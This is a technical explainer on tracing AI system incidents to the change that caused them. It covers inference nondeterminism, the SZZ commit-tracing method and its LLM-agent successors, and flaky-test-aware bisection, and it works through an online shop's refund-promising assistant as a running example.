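# Attributing AI incidents to the model or configuration change that caused them

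## What can change in an AI system, and what it means to blame a change

Attributing an AI incident means finding the change that caused it. If an assistant behaved well last week and behaves badly this week, someone may have retrained the model, reworded its instructions, replaced a document it draws on or updated the machines that run it. Software engineers have spent decades tracing faults in ordinary programs to the changes that caused them, and they have good methods for it. These methods only partly carry over to AI systems, because an AI system has many parts that change separately, often controlled by different companies, and it can fail on one run and succeed on the next even when nothing has changed.

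### The path of one request

Suppose an online shop uses a provider's language model to answer customers. A customer asks whether they can still return a bicycle they bought 40 days ago. The message goes to the harness, the software that builds the model's input, runs its tools and manages its context. The input starts with the prompt, which contains the shop's standing instructions to the model. The harness then adds the conversation so far, notes from memory (saved from this customer's earlier visits) and passages of the shop's return policy. It finds those passages in a retrieval index, a searchable store of documents. The harness also attaches settings, such as which model to use and how much effort to spend.

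The request then goes to the provider's serving software. A router sends it to a machine, safety classifiers screen it for forbidden content, and the machine processes it together with other people's requests. The machine uses the weights, the billions of numbers produced by training, to compute a probability for every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. The serving software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. If the resulting text is a command to look up the order, the harness runs the lookup, adds the result to the input and sends it all back to the serving software. A single request can also be run on more than one set of weights. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a documentation page for one of the company's 2026 models, describes an option that retries a refused request on a different model.

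Each part that can change separately is a component. Everything except the weights that shapes an answer, as it stood when the system gave that answer, is the configuration. Control and record-keeping typically look like this:

| Component | Who usually controls it | What record of changes usually exists |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider | A new model name; training details stay with the provider |
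| Prompt | The shop, or the provider for its own chatbot | Complete if it sits with the code, often none if staff edit it in a web form |
| Settings | The shop, with the provider's defaults for the rest | The shop's own values, but no changes of default |
| Harness | The shop or a software supplier | Usually complete |
| Serving software | The provider | Internal to the provider |
| Retrieval index | The shop, or whoever writes the documents | Patchy; yesterday's copy is often gone |
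| Memory | The harness writes it during use | Rarely more than the current contents |

Outsiders know least about the serving software. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* never to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID ("configuration" in a narrower sense than the one above). The promise doesn't cover the router, the safety classifiers or the logic that picks tokens. According to the same page, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause of unexpected differences on a previously stable ID. OpenAI gives customers slightly more information. Its *Advanced usage* page describes a "system fingerprint" that comes back with each response and changes when OpenAI alters something on its side, though a new fingerprint doesn't show what was altered.

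An investigator also needs to know which configuration produced the answer. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that incident reports give the exact model and system version, along with details such as temperature and random seed where these are not sensitive. They also want developers to keep change logs that cover training data, learning methods and harness code. A draft reporting form in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) has separate fields for model version and deployment configuration. But companies may keep logs only briefly or not at all. Ezell and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing.

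### Commits, diffs and regressions

Programmers keep their code under version control, which works much like the edit history of a shared document, except that the author chooses when to save a step and writes a line explaining it. Each saved step is a commit. The commits in order make up the version history, and anyone with access can restore an earlier point and run the program as it stood then. A diff lists the lines that differ between two versions, with a minus sign before each removed line and a plus sign before each new one. If the shop moves to a newer model, the whole diff may be this:

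```
- model = "claude-opus-5"
+ model = "claude-opus-5-5"
```

A regression is a worsening of behaviour from one version to a later one, and the culprit is the change that introduced a failure or raised its rate. Suppose the shop's assistant gets worse after this commit. The weights are new, but Anthropic lists other differences that come with them. The default effort drops from high to medium, so a shop that never set it now runs at medium. A biology safety classifier is added alongside the cybersecurity one. Customers no longer see the short notes that the model writes between tool calls unless the shop changes a display setting. A search through the shop's history could correctly identify this one-line commit and still leave four possible causes.

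An engineer can diff two versions of a model's weights by subtracting one from the other, but the result is nearly useless to read because it is billions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a behaviour on its own. The readable record of the change is the record of the training that produced it, which only the developer has.

### Why the same question can get different answers

Most of the variation that users notice comes from sampling. The serving software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. The draws come from a pseudo-random generator, a program that produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting number called the seed. The same seed and the same probabilities therefore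 produce the same tokens.

However, the probabilities vary slightly from run to run. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 essay from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme case: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. A model's computation consists largely of such sums. To save time, serving software processes many requests together in a batch, and the low-level programs that do the arithmetic split up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. Batch size depends on traffic, so a customer's answer can depend on how many other people are using the system at the time.

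The differences are tiny and usually change nothing, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows one such tie. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, and in another run on the same question, "have" led by a hundredth of a percentage point. Greedy decoding then picks a different word, which affects everything after it. When Thinking Machines Lab asked a model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, it got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the 103rd, 992 began to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab switched to arithmetic programs that add in the same order whatever the batch, all 1,000 answers matched.

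Researchers disagree to some extent about the mechanism. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to the scheduling of parallel threads on the chip. Thinking Machines Lab rejects that explanation for ordinary text generation and holds that a server given an identical batch produces identical output. If so, investigators could in principle reproduce an output by recording its batch and running it again. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, found an exception. On one type of chip, a request running alone still produced more than one text until they switched off a particular software library. They also found that, in 2 of 188 test queries, a change in the batch altered an agent's function call, the command that a model issues to a tool.

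Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, write the output in a form that makes the limits of a seed plain:

$$y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)$$

Here x is the prompt, s the seed, M the model's code and weights, D the deployment (engine, chips and so on), T a set of choices about the arithmetic that their system holds fixed, and B the state of the batch. Fixing the seed fixes only s, so the other variables can still change. OpenAI therefore describes the result of a fixed seed as "(mostly) deterministic", and Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when both seed and fingerprint match. Customers may not be able to set the seed or the temperature. A user's forum post, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that the seed is deprecated in one OpenAI interface and missing from the newer one, and Anthropic rejects any non-default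 temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5.

Providers can run models deterministically, and the reported slowdown from doing so shrank during 2026. In January, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) reported in *LLM-42* that a server handling eleven requests at once produced 931 tokens per second in normal operation and about 415 in deterministic mode, even though only one request needed determinism. They suggested that this slowdown might be why engineers mostly kept such modes for debugging and verification. By June, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek had built batch-independent arithmetic into its system with minimal overhead. In November, Xin and colleagues reported that the delay per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times normal. Their guarantee of determinism holds only within one deployment, one model and one set of arithmetic choices.

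Exact repetition helps an investigator rerun an old answer, but it helps much less in comparing two versions. New weights shift every probability, so the old and new versions soon produce different outputs even with the same seed, and whether either version fails on a given question is still partly luck. Investigators therefore have to run each version many times and compare failure rates. The failure rate is the share of runs on a fixed set of inputs in which a defined failure occurs.

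### Rate, incident and responsibility

Suppose the shop's assistant sometimes promises a refund that the return policy rules out. It does this in 2% of test runs before an update and in 6% after. The question "what caused this?" can mean at least three different things.

One question is which change raised the failure rate across all runs. In 1,000 runs of each version, the shop should expect about 20 failures from the old version and 60 from the new one. With enough runs, an experiment can settle whether the update is to blame, even if no single answer ever repeats.

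Another question is which change caused a specific incident, such as the promise made to one customer on one afternoon. Some of the 60 failures would have happened under the old version too, and the transcripts don't show which ones. The answer is therefore a probability, and estimating it requires rerunning the recorded situation many times.

Whether a change caused a particular failure is a separate question from whether it affected the failure rate. Xin and colleagues gave a model 1,319 school-level maths problems at three levels of server load, with greedy decoding and standard settings. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, yet overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. Load could therefore explain a particular wrong answer in that experiment, even though it had almost no effect on the error rate. Equally, an update can triple the failure rate without causing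 the failure that led to a complaint.

Responsibility for an incident depends on who knew of the risk, who had the chance to test, and what contracts and laws require. The engineer who wrote the culprit commit may have followed a plan that five colleagues approved. Tracing methods can supply evidence about who is responsible but cannot settle it. The methods and cases that follow concern only rates and incidents.

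### What software methods assume

The two best-known approaches are SZZ, which traces the lines changed by a fix back to the commits that last modified them, and bisection, which uses binary search through ordered versions to find the first bad one. In their basic form, they rely on four assumptions that are all doubtful for AI systems.

Methods that search a change history assume that it includes the change that caused the incident. The shop's history includes only its own edits. If the provider replaced a safety classifier on Tuesday, none of the shop's commits will record it, and a search will either find nothing or pick an unrelated edit from the same day.

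Methods that find a bad change by testing versions assume a reliable test, one that passes on every good version and fails on every bad one. If the old version fails 2% of the time and the new one 6%, a single run will probably pass on either, so it does little to distinguish them. More runs help only if the tester has a sensible rule for interpreting them. A tester who calls a version bad after any failure in 50 independent runs will wrongly condemn the old version about 64% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) and still clear the new one about 4.5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰).

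*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs of coding agents, with each set-up repeated ten times on the same 500 tasks. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical repeats, and setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the spread. A four-point jump falls within that range. The shop should see somewhat less scatter, because rates near zero vary less. Over 500 independent runs at a true rate of 2%, the standard deviation is about 0.6 points.

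The third assumption is that a single change caused the incident. Suppose a reworded prompt or a lower effort setting would each raise the failure rate from 2% to 3% on its own, but both together raise it to 6%. This is an interaction, a joint effect that differs from the sum of the separate ones. Bisection will identify whichever change came second, although undoing either one would remove most of the increase.

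Finally, the methods assume that a bug stays once introduced. Bisection discards half the history at each step because it assumes that every version after a bad one is also bad. This is mostly true of code until someone fixes the bug, but problems in documents, memories or a provider's machines may go away without a change to the code. For example, an outdated return policy that sat in a shop's retrieval index from Tuesday to Thursday can raise the failure rate for those two days. On Friday, the shop can test every version of its code against the corrected index and find nothing wrong.

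## Tracing a fix back to the commit that introduced the bug

SZZ works backwards from a bug fix to find the commit that introduced the bug. It is named after Jacek Śliwerski, Thomas Zimmermann and Andreas Zeller, who proposed it in 2005. Researchers use it to label old commits as buggy or clean, for example to train tools that predict which new commits will introduce bugs. Maintainers need to know which commit introduced a security flaw to work out which released versions contain it.

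SZZ relies on the assumption that the lines people change to fix a bug are the lines that introduced it. Because it never runs the program, a failure that occurs at random cannot directly cause it to identify the wrong commit.

### SZZ on a four-line program

Suppose the online shop accepts returns for 30 days after delivery, and a short function checks whether a customer is still in time. Just before the fix, the function looks like this, with the commit that last touched each line on the left:

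```
A   def can_return(order, today):
B       # customers have 30 days
C       age = today - order.ordered
A       return age.days <= 30
```

The version control system Git produces such a listing with a command called `git blame`. Commit C was a clean-up of the date handling. It replaced `order.delivered` with `order.ordered`, so the shop began counting from the day of purchase and turned away customers whose parcels had arrived late. After a complaint, a programmer commits this fix:

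```
-       # customers have 30 days
+       # customers have 30 days from delivery
-       age = today - order.ordered
+       age = today - order.delivered
```

SZZ then goes through four steps.

1. Find the fix. The original method looks for commits whose messages refer to a bug report, such as "Fix bug 88".
2. List the lines that the fix removed. Git records a changed line as one removal and one addition, so there are two here, the comment and the subtraction.
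3. Run `git blame` on those lines in the version just before the fix. The comment leads to B and the subtraction to C.
4. Drop any candidate that cannot be responsible, mainly commits made after someone had already reported the bug. Whatever remains is the answer, in this case B and C.

C is the culprit and B is innocent. Two measures describe the result. Precision is the share of the named commits that are culprits, here 1/2. Recall is the share of the culprits that the method names, here 1/1. F1 combines them:

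$$F_1 = 2\cdot\frac{\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

For the example, this gives 0.67. F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a method can't score well by naming every commit. Most of the studies below calculate both measures for each fix, average them over all fixes and compute F1 from the averages.

Most variants of SZZ try to exclude commits that, like B, did not introduce the bug. AG-SZZ ignores changes to comments, blank lines and formatting. MA-SZZ also ignores commits that change no code, such as merges of two lines of development. RA-SZZ skips refactorings, which reorganise code without altering what it does, but its detector only works on Java. R-SZZ keeps only the most recent candidate, and L-SZZ keeps only the one that changed the most lines. In the example, AG-SZZ and R-SZZ would both correctly return only C, because both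 filter out the comment.

### How often SZZ is right

Measuring accuracy requires a large set of fixes whose bug-introducing commits are known, and the Linux kernel has one. Since October 2013, kernel developers have tagged bug fixes with "Fixes:" and the identifier of the commit that introduced the bug, and other developers review the tag along with the code. Lyu, Kang and colleagues ran six implementations on 76,046 such fixes in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023).

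| Implementation | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SZZ | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| AG-SZZ | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| MA-SZZ | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| L-SZZ | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| R-SZZ | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| PyDriller (a Python tool that skips comments) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The refinements helped very little here. R-SZZ and L-SZZ gain precision because they return only one commit and 96% of the Linux fixes have a single bug-introducing commit, but they lose about as much recall. The six algorithms also tend to fail on the same fixes. Together they found 47,352 of the 79,649 bug-introducing commits that the developers had named and missed the rest, about two in five.

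*A comprehensive evaluation of SZZ Variants through a developer-informed oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2023) offers a broader test than a single project can. The researchers searched 24 million commits on the code-hosting site GitHub for messages in which a developer identifies the commit that introduced the bug, such as "fixes a search bug introduced by 2508e12". A language-processing program picked out 4,585 candidates, and two people checked each one, keeping 2,304. On the 1,258 fixes in eight common programming languages, the original SZZ reached an F1 of 0.49 and R-SZZ 0.61. Filtering out commits made after the bug report raised R-SZZ to 0.67, but that is a best case, because few of the fixes had a bug report and the researchers assumed that for the rest one had arrived a minute after the bug was introduced. On the 119 fixes with real reports, R-SZZ with the filter scored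 0.61.

In both tests the right answer is a developer's opinion, which nobody confirmed by experiment. Lyu and colleagues checked 383 of the Linux tags by hand and judged about four in five to be clearly right. Some of the others pointed to an earlier, incomplete fix, or to a commit that added a function that only later became involved in a bug. The checkers didn't know the kernel well enough to judge 26 of the tags.

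Both tests also skip the first step of SZZ, because they supply a commit that a developer has already described as a fix. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with SZZ and features*, examined that step in 38 Apache Software Foundation projects. For every 100 reports correctly labelled "bug", another 74 had the label but were really something else, such as a request for an improvement. About a quarter of the links between commits and reports were also wrong. As a result, only about half of the commits that SZZ identified as bug fixes were bug fixes, and it missed about a fifth of the real ones. When SZZ starts from a commit that did not fix a bug, everything it returns is wrong, so its accuracy from start to finish must be lower than the figures in the table.

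### Why the trace fails

Lyu and colleagues also sorted the 76,046 fixes by what happened when they ran the original SZZ on them:

| Outcome | Share of fixes |
|---|---|
| SZZ found every culprit | 57.7% |
| SZZ found some of the culprits | 1.3% |
| The fix removed no line | 17.5% |
| The culprit added no line | 0.5% |
| The culprit was further back in the history of a changed line | 4.1% |
| The culprit was elsewhere in the history of the same function | 6.6% |
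| The culprit was elsewhere in the history of the same file | 5.2% |
| The culprit was only in the history of other files | 7.2% |

The largest group of failures comes from what researchers call ghost commits. For example, when a program crashes because a value is missing, the usual fix is to add a check for it. This fix removes no lines, so `git blame` has nothing to trace and SZZ returns no answer. The rate of ghost commits is 17.47% for Linux, while an earlier study of Apache projects found a median of 7.64%.

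A fix that adds the crucial line but also removes an unrelated one is more dangerous, because SZZ then gives a wrong answer. Rosa and colleagues describe a computer game in which a programmer had simplified a chain of conditions and forgotten the last branch. The fix restored the branch and deleted two unrelated lines, which are the only lines SZZ follows.

Tracing also fails when the culprit commit changed none of the files that the fix changed. One Linux commit changed a constant used in several files, each of which then needed a unit conversion. The author missed one file, and the later fix changed only that file, so its history does not include the culprit. Over 13% of the Linux culprits share no file with their fix. The table shows a smaller figure because it assigns each failed fix to only one row, and many of these fixes were already counted as ghost commits.

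Lyu and colleagues looked further back than the last change to a line by repeating `git blame` until they reached the first version of each line. This recovered the 4.1% in the table but produced a longer list of candidate commits, since those lines had passed through 3.8 commits on average.

Higo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) isolated these conditions in *SZZBench* by building 279 small artificial histories, each with a known culprit and a known difficulty. They ran four tools in nine configurations. No configuration solved any of the 17 histories in which the bug was an omission or a deletion, and in the 14 of those where the fix only added code, none named a commit. They also tried a deliberately naive rule that always blames the second commit. It solved 160 histories and PyDriller solved 161, but only 97 histories were solved by both. Artificial histories can't show how often each difficulty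 occurs in practice, but the fact that such a rule can nearly win this test is a reason not to judge any of these tools by one overall score.

### Language models as detectives

Since 2025 the larger gains have come from language models that read the fix. *LLM4SZZ* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the tracing step but uses a model to choose which lines to trace and to judge which of the resulting commits introduced the bug. In one Linux fix, three removed lines were possible starting points. The model read the commit message, which was about a list that several processes could change at once, and discarded a line that only declared variables. Tracing the other two lines led to two commits. One had only changed what a log message printed, so the model ruled it out and correctly identified the other. If the model can't tell the buggy version of a program from the repaired one, the method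 instead ranks the suspicious lines and traces those.

Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, went further by using an agent, a language model that can run searches and open files. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.5. Their SZZ-Agent first runs ordinary SZZ and has the agent choose one of the candidates or reject them all. If it rejects them, or if there are none, the agent searches the full history of every file the fix touched. It opens the version in the middle, judges by reading whether the bug is already there, and discards the half of the history that this rules out. It repeats this until a few dozen commits remain, then picks one directly.

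On 200 fixes from the same Linux data, plain SZZ had an F1 of 0.54, LLM4SZZ 0.64 and SZZ-Agent 0.77. Twenty years of refinements to SZZ had added 10 points, and the agent added another 13. The stronger model doesn't explain the difference, since LLM4SZZ reached only 0.65 with Opus 4.5. The agent was also ahead on three other collections of C and Java fixes, with scores between 0.60 and 0.75.

Opus 4.5 might have memorized the answers, because the Linux history is public, including its "Fixes:" tags. Risse and Böhme therefore collected 100 fixes from September 2025 to January 2026, after the model's training data ended. SZZ-Agent scored 0.81 on them, against 0.56 for plain SZZ. The training data may include the commits that introduced these bugs, but it cannot include the tags that identify them.

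They then tested what the agent relies on by withholding parts of its evidence. The agent scored 0.73 with only the fix's diff and 0.77 with only its commit message. Without either, it scored 0.48, below plain SZZ (which always has the diff). The agent's advantage thus depends on the purpose of the fix being written down, or at least being clear from the diff.

The binary search was unnecessary. When the researchers gave the agent all the commits to the affected files at once, it did slightly better for half the cost, about $0.33 per fix. This version, Simple-SZZ-Agent, handled histories of a thousand commits without reading most of them. It searched the candidates for short strings from the fix, typically about 21 characters long. One fix replaced a call to `fsleep()`, which is forbidden in certain parts of the kernel. The agent searched for "fsleep" and found the commit that had introduced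 the call. The same kind of search works on ghost commits. For a fix that only added a check, the agent took a function name from the message and found the commit that had created the function. The best of several pairings of agent software and model scored 0.86.

With Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Simple-SZZ-Agent got 13 of the 100 recent fixes wrong. In four cases, the commit that introduced the bug was never a candidate because it was in a file the fix hadn't touched. In three, the agent found the right code but chose a commit that had modified it instead of the one that introduced the bug. Two answers were within three commits of the right one. In another three cases, the developers' label looked doubtful, and the last case was too complicated for the researchers to judge. Better reading of the candidate commits could fix at most five of the 13 errors, and fixing the four with missing candidates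 would require a wider search.

*AGENTSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as the Linux study, tests that wider search by giving a cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, five tools that cover the whole repository. The model can trace a line, open a commit, search all versions for a string, follow a function's history or search a single version. On 1,500 Linux fixes, AgentSZZ had an F1 of 0.748, against 0.593 for LLM4SZZ with the same model. It identified 64% of the culprits behind ghost commits, against 40% for LLM4SZZ. For culprits that shared no file with the fix, the figures were 43% and 16%. These scores aren't directly comparable with Risse and Böhme's, because the samples and models differ and the AgentSZZ study pools all commits before calculating precision and recall. The study does show that an agent can solve some of the cases where line tracing fails, at about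 one cent per fix.

The team also reviewed 50 of AgentSZZ's errors. In 24, the agent chose a plausible commit near the right one, and in 11 it chose a later, related commit. It reported high confidence in 40 of the 50, so an investigator can't rely on the agent to flag its own mistakes.

In *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (October 2026), Kondo, Kondo and colleagues dropped the special tools and candidate lists. They gave Claude Code, now with Claude Sonnet 5, a repository and a fix and let it choose how to search. In about 80% of runs, it read through the list of commit messages before opening any diff. On 79 Java fixes from the GitHub collection, its F1 was 0.771, compared with 0.696 for Simple-SZZ-Agent.

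Kondo and colleagues also found problems with the test itself. Earlier studies, including Risse and Böhme's, had hidden the culprit commit's identifier from the agent, but 32 of the 79 fix messages contained other clues, such as a date, an author or a description of the feature that introduced the bug. Kondo and colleagues removed these clues before running their agent. Among its failures, they found wrong labels and cases where it was unclear what should count as the culprit. After they repaired the dataset, the score rose to 0.938. That score may be slightly too high, since the repairs were based on cases the agent had got wrong, but it suggests that much of the remaining error comes from the labels.

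### The same methods on a prompt

All of these scores come from program code, mostly C and Java. Higo and colleagues found no earlier work on SZZ that explicitly dealt with faults in configuration files and other material outside ordinary source code, and a prompt is closer to those. An invented history shows which parts of the method carry over. The shop keeps its prompt under version control, and `git blame` lists it like this:

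```
P1   1 March    You answer questions from customers of a bicycle shop.
P1   1 March    Base answers about returns on the return policy.
P2   12 March   If a customer is unhappy, offer whatever puts it right.
P3   20 March   Keep answers under 80 words.
```

Commit P2, with the message "Warmer tone for complaints", raised the share of runs in which the assistant promises a forbidden refund from 2% to 6%. In early April the shop notices and rewrites the line:

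```
- If a customer is unhappy, offer whatever puts it right.
+ If a customer is unhappy, offer what the return policy allows.
```

SZZ correctly traces the removed line to P2. The trace did not require program code. It worked because the shop fixed the sentence that caused the problem.

But the shop could have left that sentence alone and added a new one: "Never promise a refund that the return policy rules out." This is a ghost commit, and SZZ returns nothing. Adding a prohibition is an obvious way to repair a prompt, since no one has to know which existing sentence is at fault, so ghost commits may well be more common in prompts than in Linux. For code, one variant of SZZ handles this by tracing the other lines in the block around the addition. A prompt has no such blocks, and any sentence can affect how the model treats any other, so the same method would return P1, P2 and P3.

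Small edits cause more trouble in prompts than in code. Suppose that on 25 March someone had changed "puts it right" to "puts things right". SZZ would then attribute the refunds to that commit. In code, AG-SZZ can safely skip changes to comments and formatting because they don't affect what the program does. But everything in a prompt is input to the model, so no kind of edit can be assumed harmless, and these filters have no sound equivalent for prompts.

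Prompts also tend to have long lines, sometimes whole paragraphs, and `git blame` reports only the last person to change each line. Tracing individual words would be more precise. Higo and colleagues tried the equivalent for code and found that it solved 31 artificial histories that line tracing failed, but failed 23 that line tracing solved. Many of those failures were fixes like changing `return locked` to `return !locked`, which replaces a line but only inserts a symbol, leaving no deleted symbol to trace. A shop would create the same problem if it fixed its prompt by inserting "within the return policy" into a sentence.

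An emergency rollback can also cause SZZ to identify the wrong commit. If the shop withdraws P2 on a Friday and restores it on Monday, `git blame` may give Monday's commit as the origin of the line. Rosa and colleagues found this in ordinary code, where a second round of tracing led to the right commit.

A commit labelled as a fix may not have fixed anything. The mislabelled fixes that Herbold and colleagues found were mostly record-keeping errors, but with an AI system, even a careful engineer can mistake a useless edit for a repair, because a short series of test runs may pass by luck. If the engineer then writes "Fixed refund promises" in the commit message, SZZ traces the edited line to someone who had nothing to do with the problem.

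### When the cause is in the weights

In a second version of the example, P2 did no harm when it went in, and the failure rate stayed at 2% until 28 March. That day the shop switched to a newer model, which follows "whatever puts it right" more literally, and the rate rose. The shop rewrote P2's sentence as before, and the rate dropped back to 2%. SZZ still traces the fix to P2, even though failures rose only after the model switch.

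Whether that is wrong depends on the definition of a culprit. If the culprit is the change that raised the failure rate, it is the model switch. AgentSZZ would probably pick P2, because its instructions rule out commits that merely expose or trigger an existing bug. Higo and colleagues require a correct answer to include every commit without which the failure would not occur, so they would require both. Ordinary software has the same problem, and it was one of the difficulties Kondo and colleagues ran into. Such cases seem likely to be more common in AI systems, where an ambiguous sentence can sit in a prompt for months until a new model responds to it differently.

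SZZ is weakest here because a prompt is the easiest component to repair, whatever caused the problem. A customer of a model provider can't retrain the model, so it edits the prompt. Even providers do this, as when OpenAI added a prompt line about goblins to curb a habit that came from training. The fix is then in a different component from the change that caused the problem, much like the Linux bugs whose fixes share no file with the commits that introduced them. AgentSZZ could search the shop's settings file and find the line that changed the model name, but it could not find a change the provider made.

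If the provider does repair the weights, SZZ would have to treat them as a file and each number as a line. Since each retraining can change nearly every number, SZZ would trace the fix to the previous training run every time, even if the habit had entered the model three versions earlier. The training records may be more useful. If the repair deletes a set of examples from the training data, and the list of data sets is under version control, SZZ can find the commit that added the set.

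Agents share some of these problems and ease others. Even though the fix added a sentence about refunds and removed no line to trace, an agent can read the history, notice the message "Warmer tone for complaints" and suspect P2. Searching for short strings, which worked so well on Linux, will help less. Programmers must spell a function's name the same way everywhere, but P2's sentence doesn't contain the word "refund", which appears in the new sentence. Commit messages therefore matter more, and a company whose staff edit the prompt in a web form may not have any.

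An agent that reads a kernel commit can often see that a check is missing, but a prompt instruction such as "offer whatever puts it right" gives it only a reason for suspicion, because the wording doesn't show how often a given model will act on it. For prompts, SZZ and its successors are therefore best used to list suspects, which the shop can test by removing each one and comparing failure rates.

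## Searching the version history when tests fail at random

Bisection finds the change that caused a failure by running old versions of a program. It needs a test, a version known to pass it, and a later version known to fail it. Unlike SZZ, it doesn't need a fix, so engineers can start on the day of an incident. But it relies on test results, so random failures can lead to the wrong change.

### How one wrong result misleads bisection

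Suppose the shop has changed its prompt 16 times since a version that worked well, and change 11 caused the problem. Bisection tests the version in the middle of the remaining candidates. If that version passes, the cause must be a later change, and if it fails, the cause is the change that produced it or an earlier one. The table shows the search with correct results and then with one wrong result at the second step.

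| Step | All results correct | Suspects left | Step 2 wrong | Suspects left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version 8 passes | 9–16 | Version 8 passes | 9–16 |
| 2 | Version 12 fails | 9–12 | Version 12 passes | 13–16 |
| 3 | Version 10 passes | 11–12 | Version 14 fails | 13–14 |
| 4 | Version 11 fails | 11 | Version 13 fails | 13 |

Each test halves the list, so a search through *n* candidates takes about log₂ *n* tests, or ten for a thousand commits. In the second search, the results at steps 3 and 4 are correct, but the version that caused the failure is already off the list, and bisection never rechecks versions it has ruled out. The search ends at version 13, with no indication that this is wrong. If each test has a 5% chance of a wrong result, a ten-step search avoids all errors only about 60% of the time.

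The refund problem, with failure rates of 2% and 6%, is far worse because a single run on a bad version passes 94% of the time. With one run per version, the search above would identify version 16, the newest, as the cause about 81% of the time. It would correctly identify version 11 about 0.3% of the time.

Bisection is also unreliable on ordinary software. Syzbot, an automatic testing system for the Linux kernel, bisects the crashes it finds. *How Well Industry-Level Cause Bisection Works in Real-World* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared its results on 1,070 bugs with the developers' "Fixes:" tags. Syzbot was right for 34% of the bugs, wrong for 41% and gave no answer for the rest. Some of the tags are doubtful, as the SZZ studies found, but that can't explain most of the errors.

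Half of the failures began when a version that contained the bug didn't crash. In 12 of 20 such cases that the researchers examined by hand, the crash depended on the timing of parallel operations. In the other eight, the kernel had changed so much that the test didn't trigger the bug in older versions. The shop could have the same problem if a test conversation that produces a refund promise today doesn't produce one under a prompt from two months ago.

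Another 30% of the failures began when a version without the bug crashed, usually because of an unrelated bug. Syzbot treats any crash as the one it is looking for. The shop would make the same mistake if it counted every bad answer as a refund promise, so it needs to define the failure precisely before it starts searching.

The obvious remedy is to repeat each test. *Flake bisect*, a documentation page for V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, describes a tool that first reruns the test on a bad version, doubling the number of repetitions until it sees enough failures (four, for example). The tool then uses that number of repetitions throughout the search and calls a version bad if the test fails even once.

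This rule works if good versions never fail. But as the earlier example of 50 runs showed, it usually marks a good version as bad if that version fails 2% of the time, so the search would tend to identify a commit that is too old.

### Google's probabilistic search

In *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (2023), Henderson, Dorward and colleagues at Google describe a method that keeps a probability that each suspect commit caused a test failure. It is impractical for Google to run every test after every commit, so when a test fails, the culprit may be any of the commits since the last pass. There may also be no culprit, because the test is flaky and failed by chance.

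The search starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each suspect and to "no culprit". These probabilities add up to 1 and can all be equal. Google's production system gives more weight to commits whose files are closely connected to the test, and sets the probability of "no culprit" from the history of real and chance failures.

The method also needs an estimate of the flake rate *f*, the chance that the test fails although nothing is broken. It then assumes the following:

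| Tested version | Chance of a pass | Chance of a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Before the culprit | 1 − *f* | *f* |
| At or after the culprit | 0 | 1 |

If there is no culprit, the method treats every version as if it came before one. After each run, the method uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities. It multiplies each suspect's probability by the chance of that result if the suspect were the culprit, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

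To choose the next version, the method adds up the probabilities from the oldest suspect onwards until the total reaches one half. It tests the version just before that point if the culprit could still be there or earlier, because a pass there would clear all the earlier suspects. Otherwise it tests the version at that point. With four suspects, equal priors and a flake rate of 10%, a search might go like this:

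| Result | Suspect 1 | Suspect 2 | Suspect 3 | Suspect 4 | No culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Version 2 fails | 43.5% | 43.5% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Version 1 passes | 0% | 76.9% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Version 2 fails again | 0% | 97.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The first failure divides the weight of suspects 3 and 4 by ten relative to the first two. Ordinary bisection would eliminate them, but here later results could still make them likely again. A pass does eliminate suspects, because the method assumes that a broken version never passes. If a test has often failed by chance before, "no culprit" starts with a high probability, and the search begins by rerunning the test on the newest version, where a single pass eliminates every suspect.

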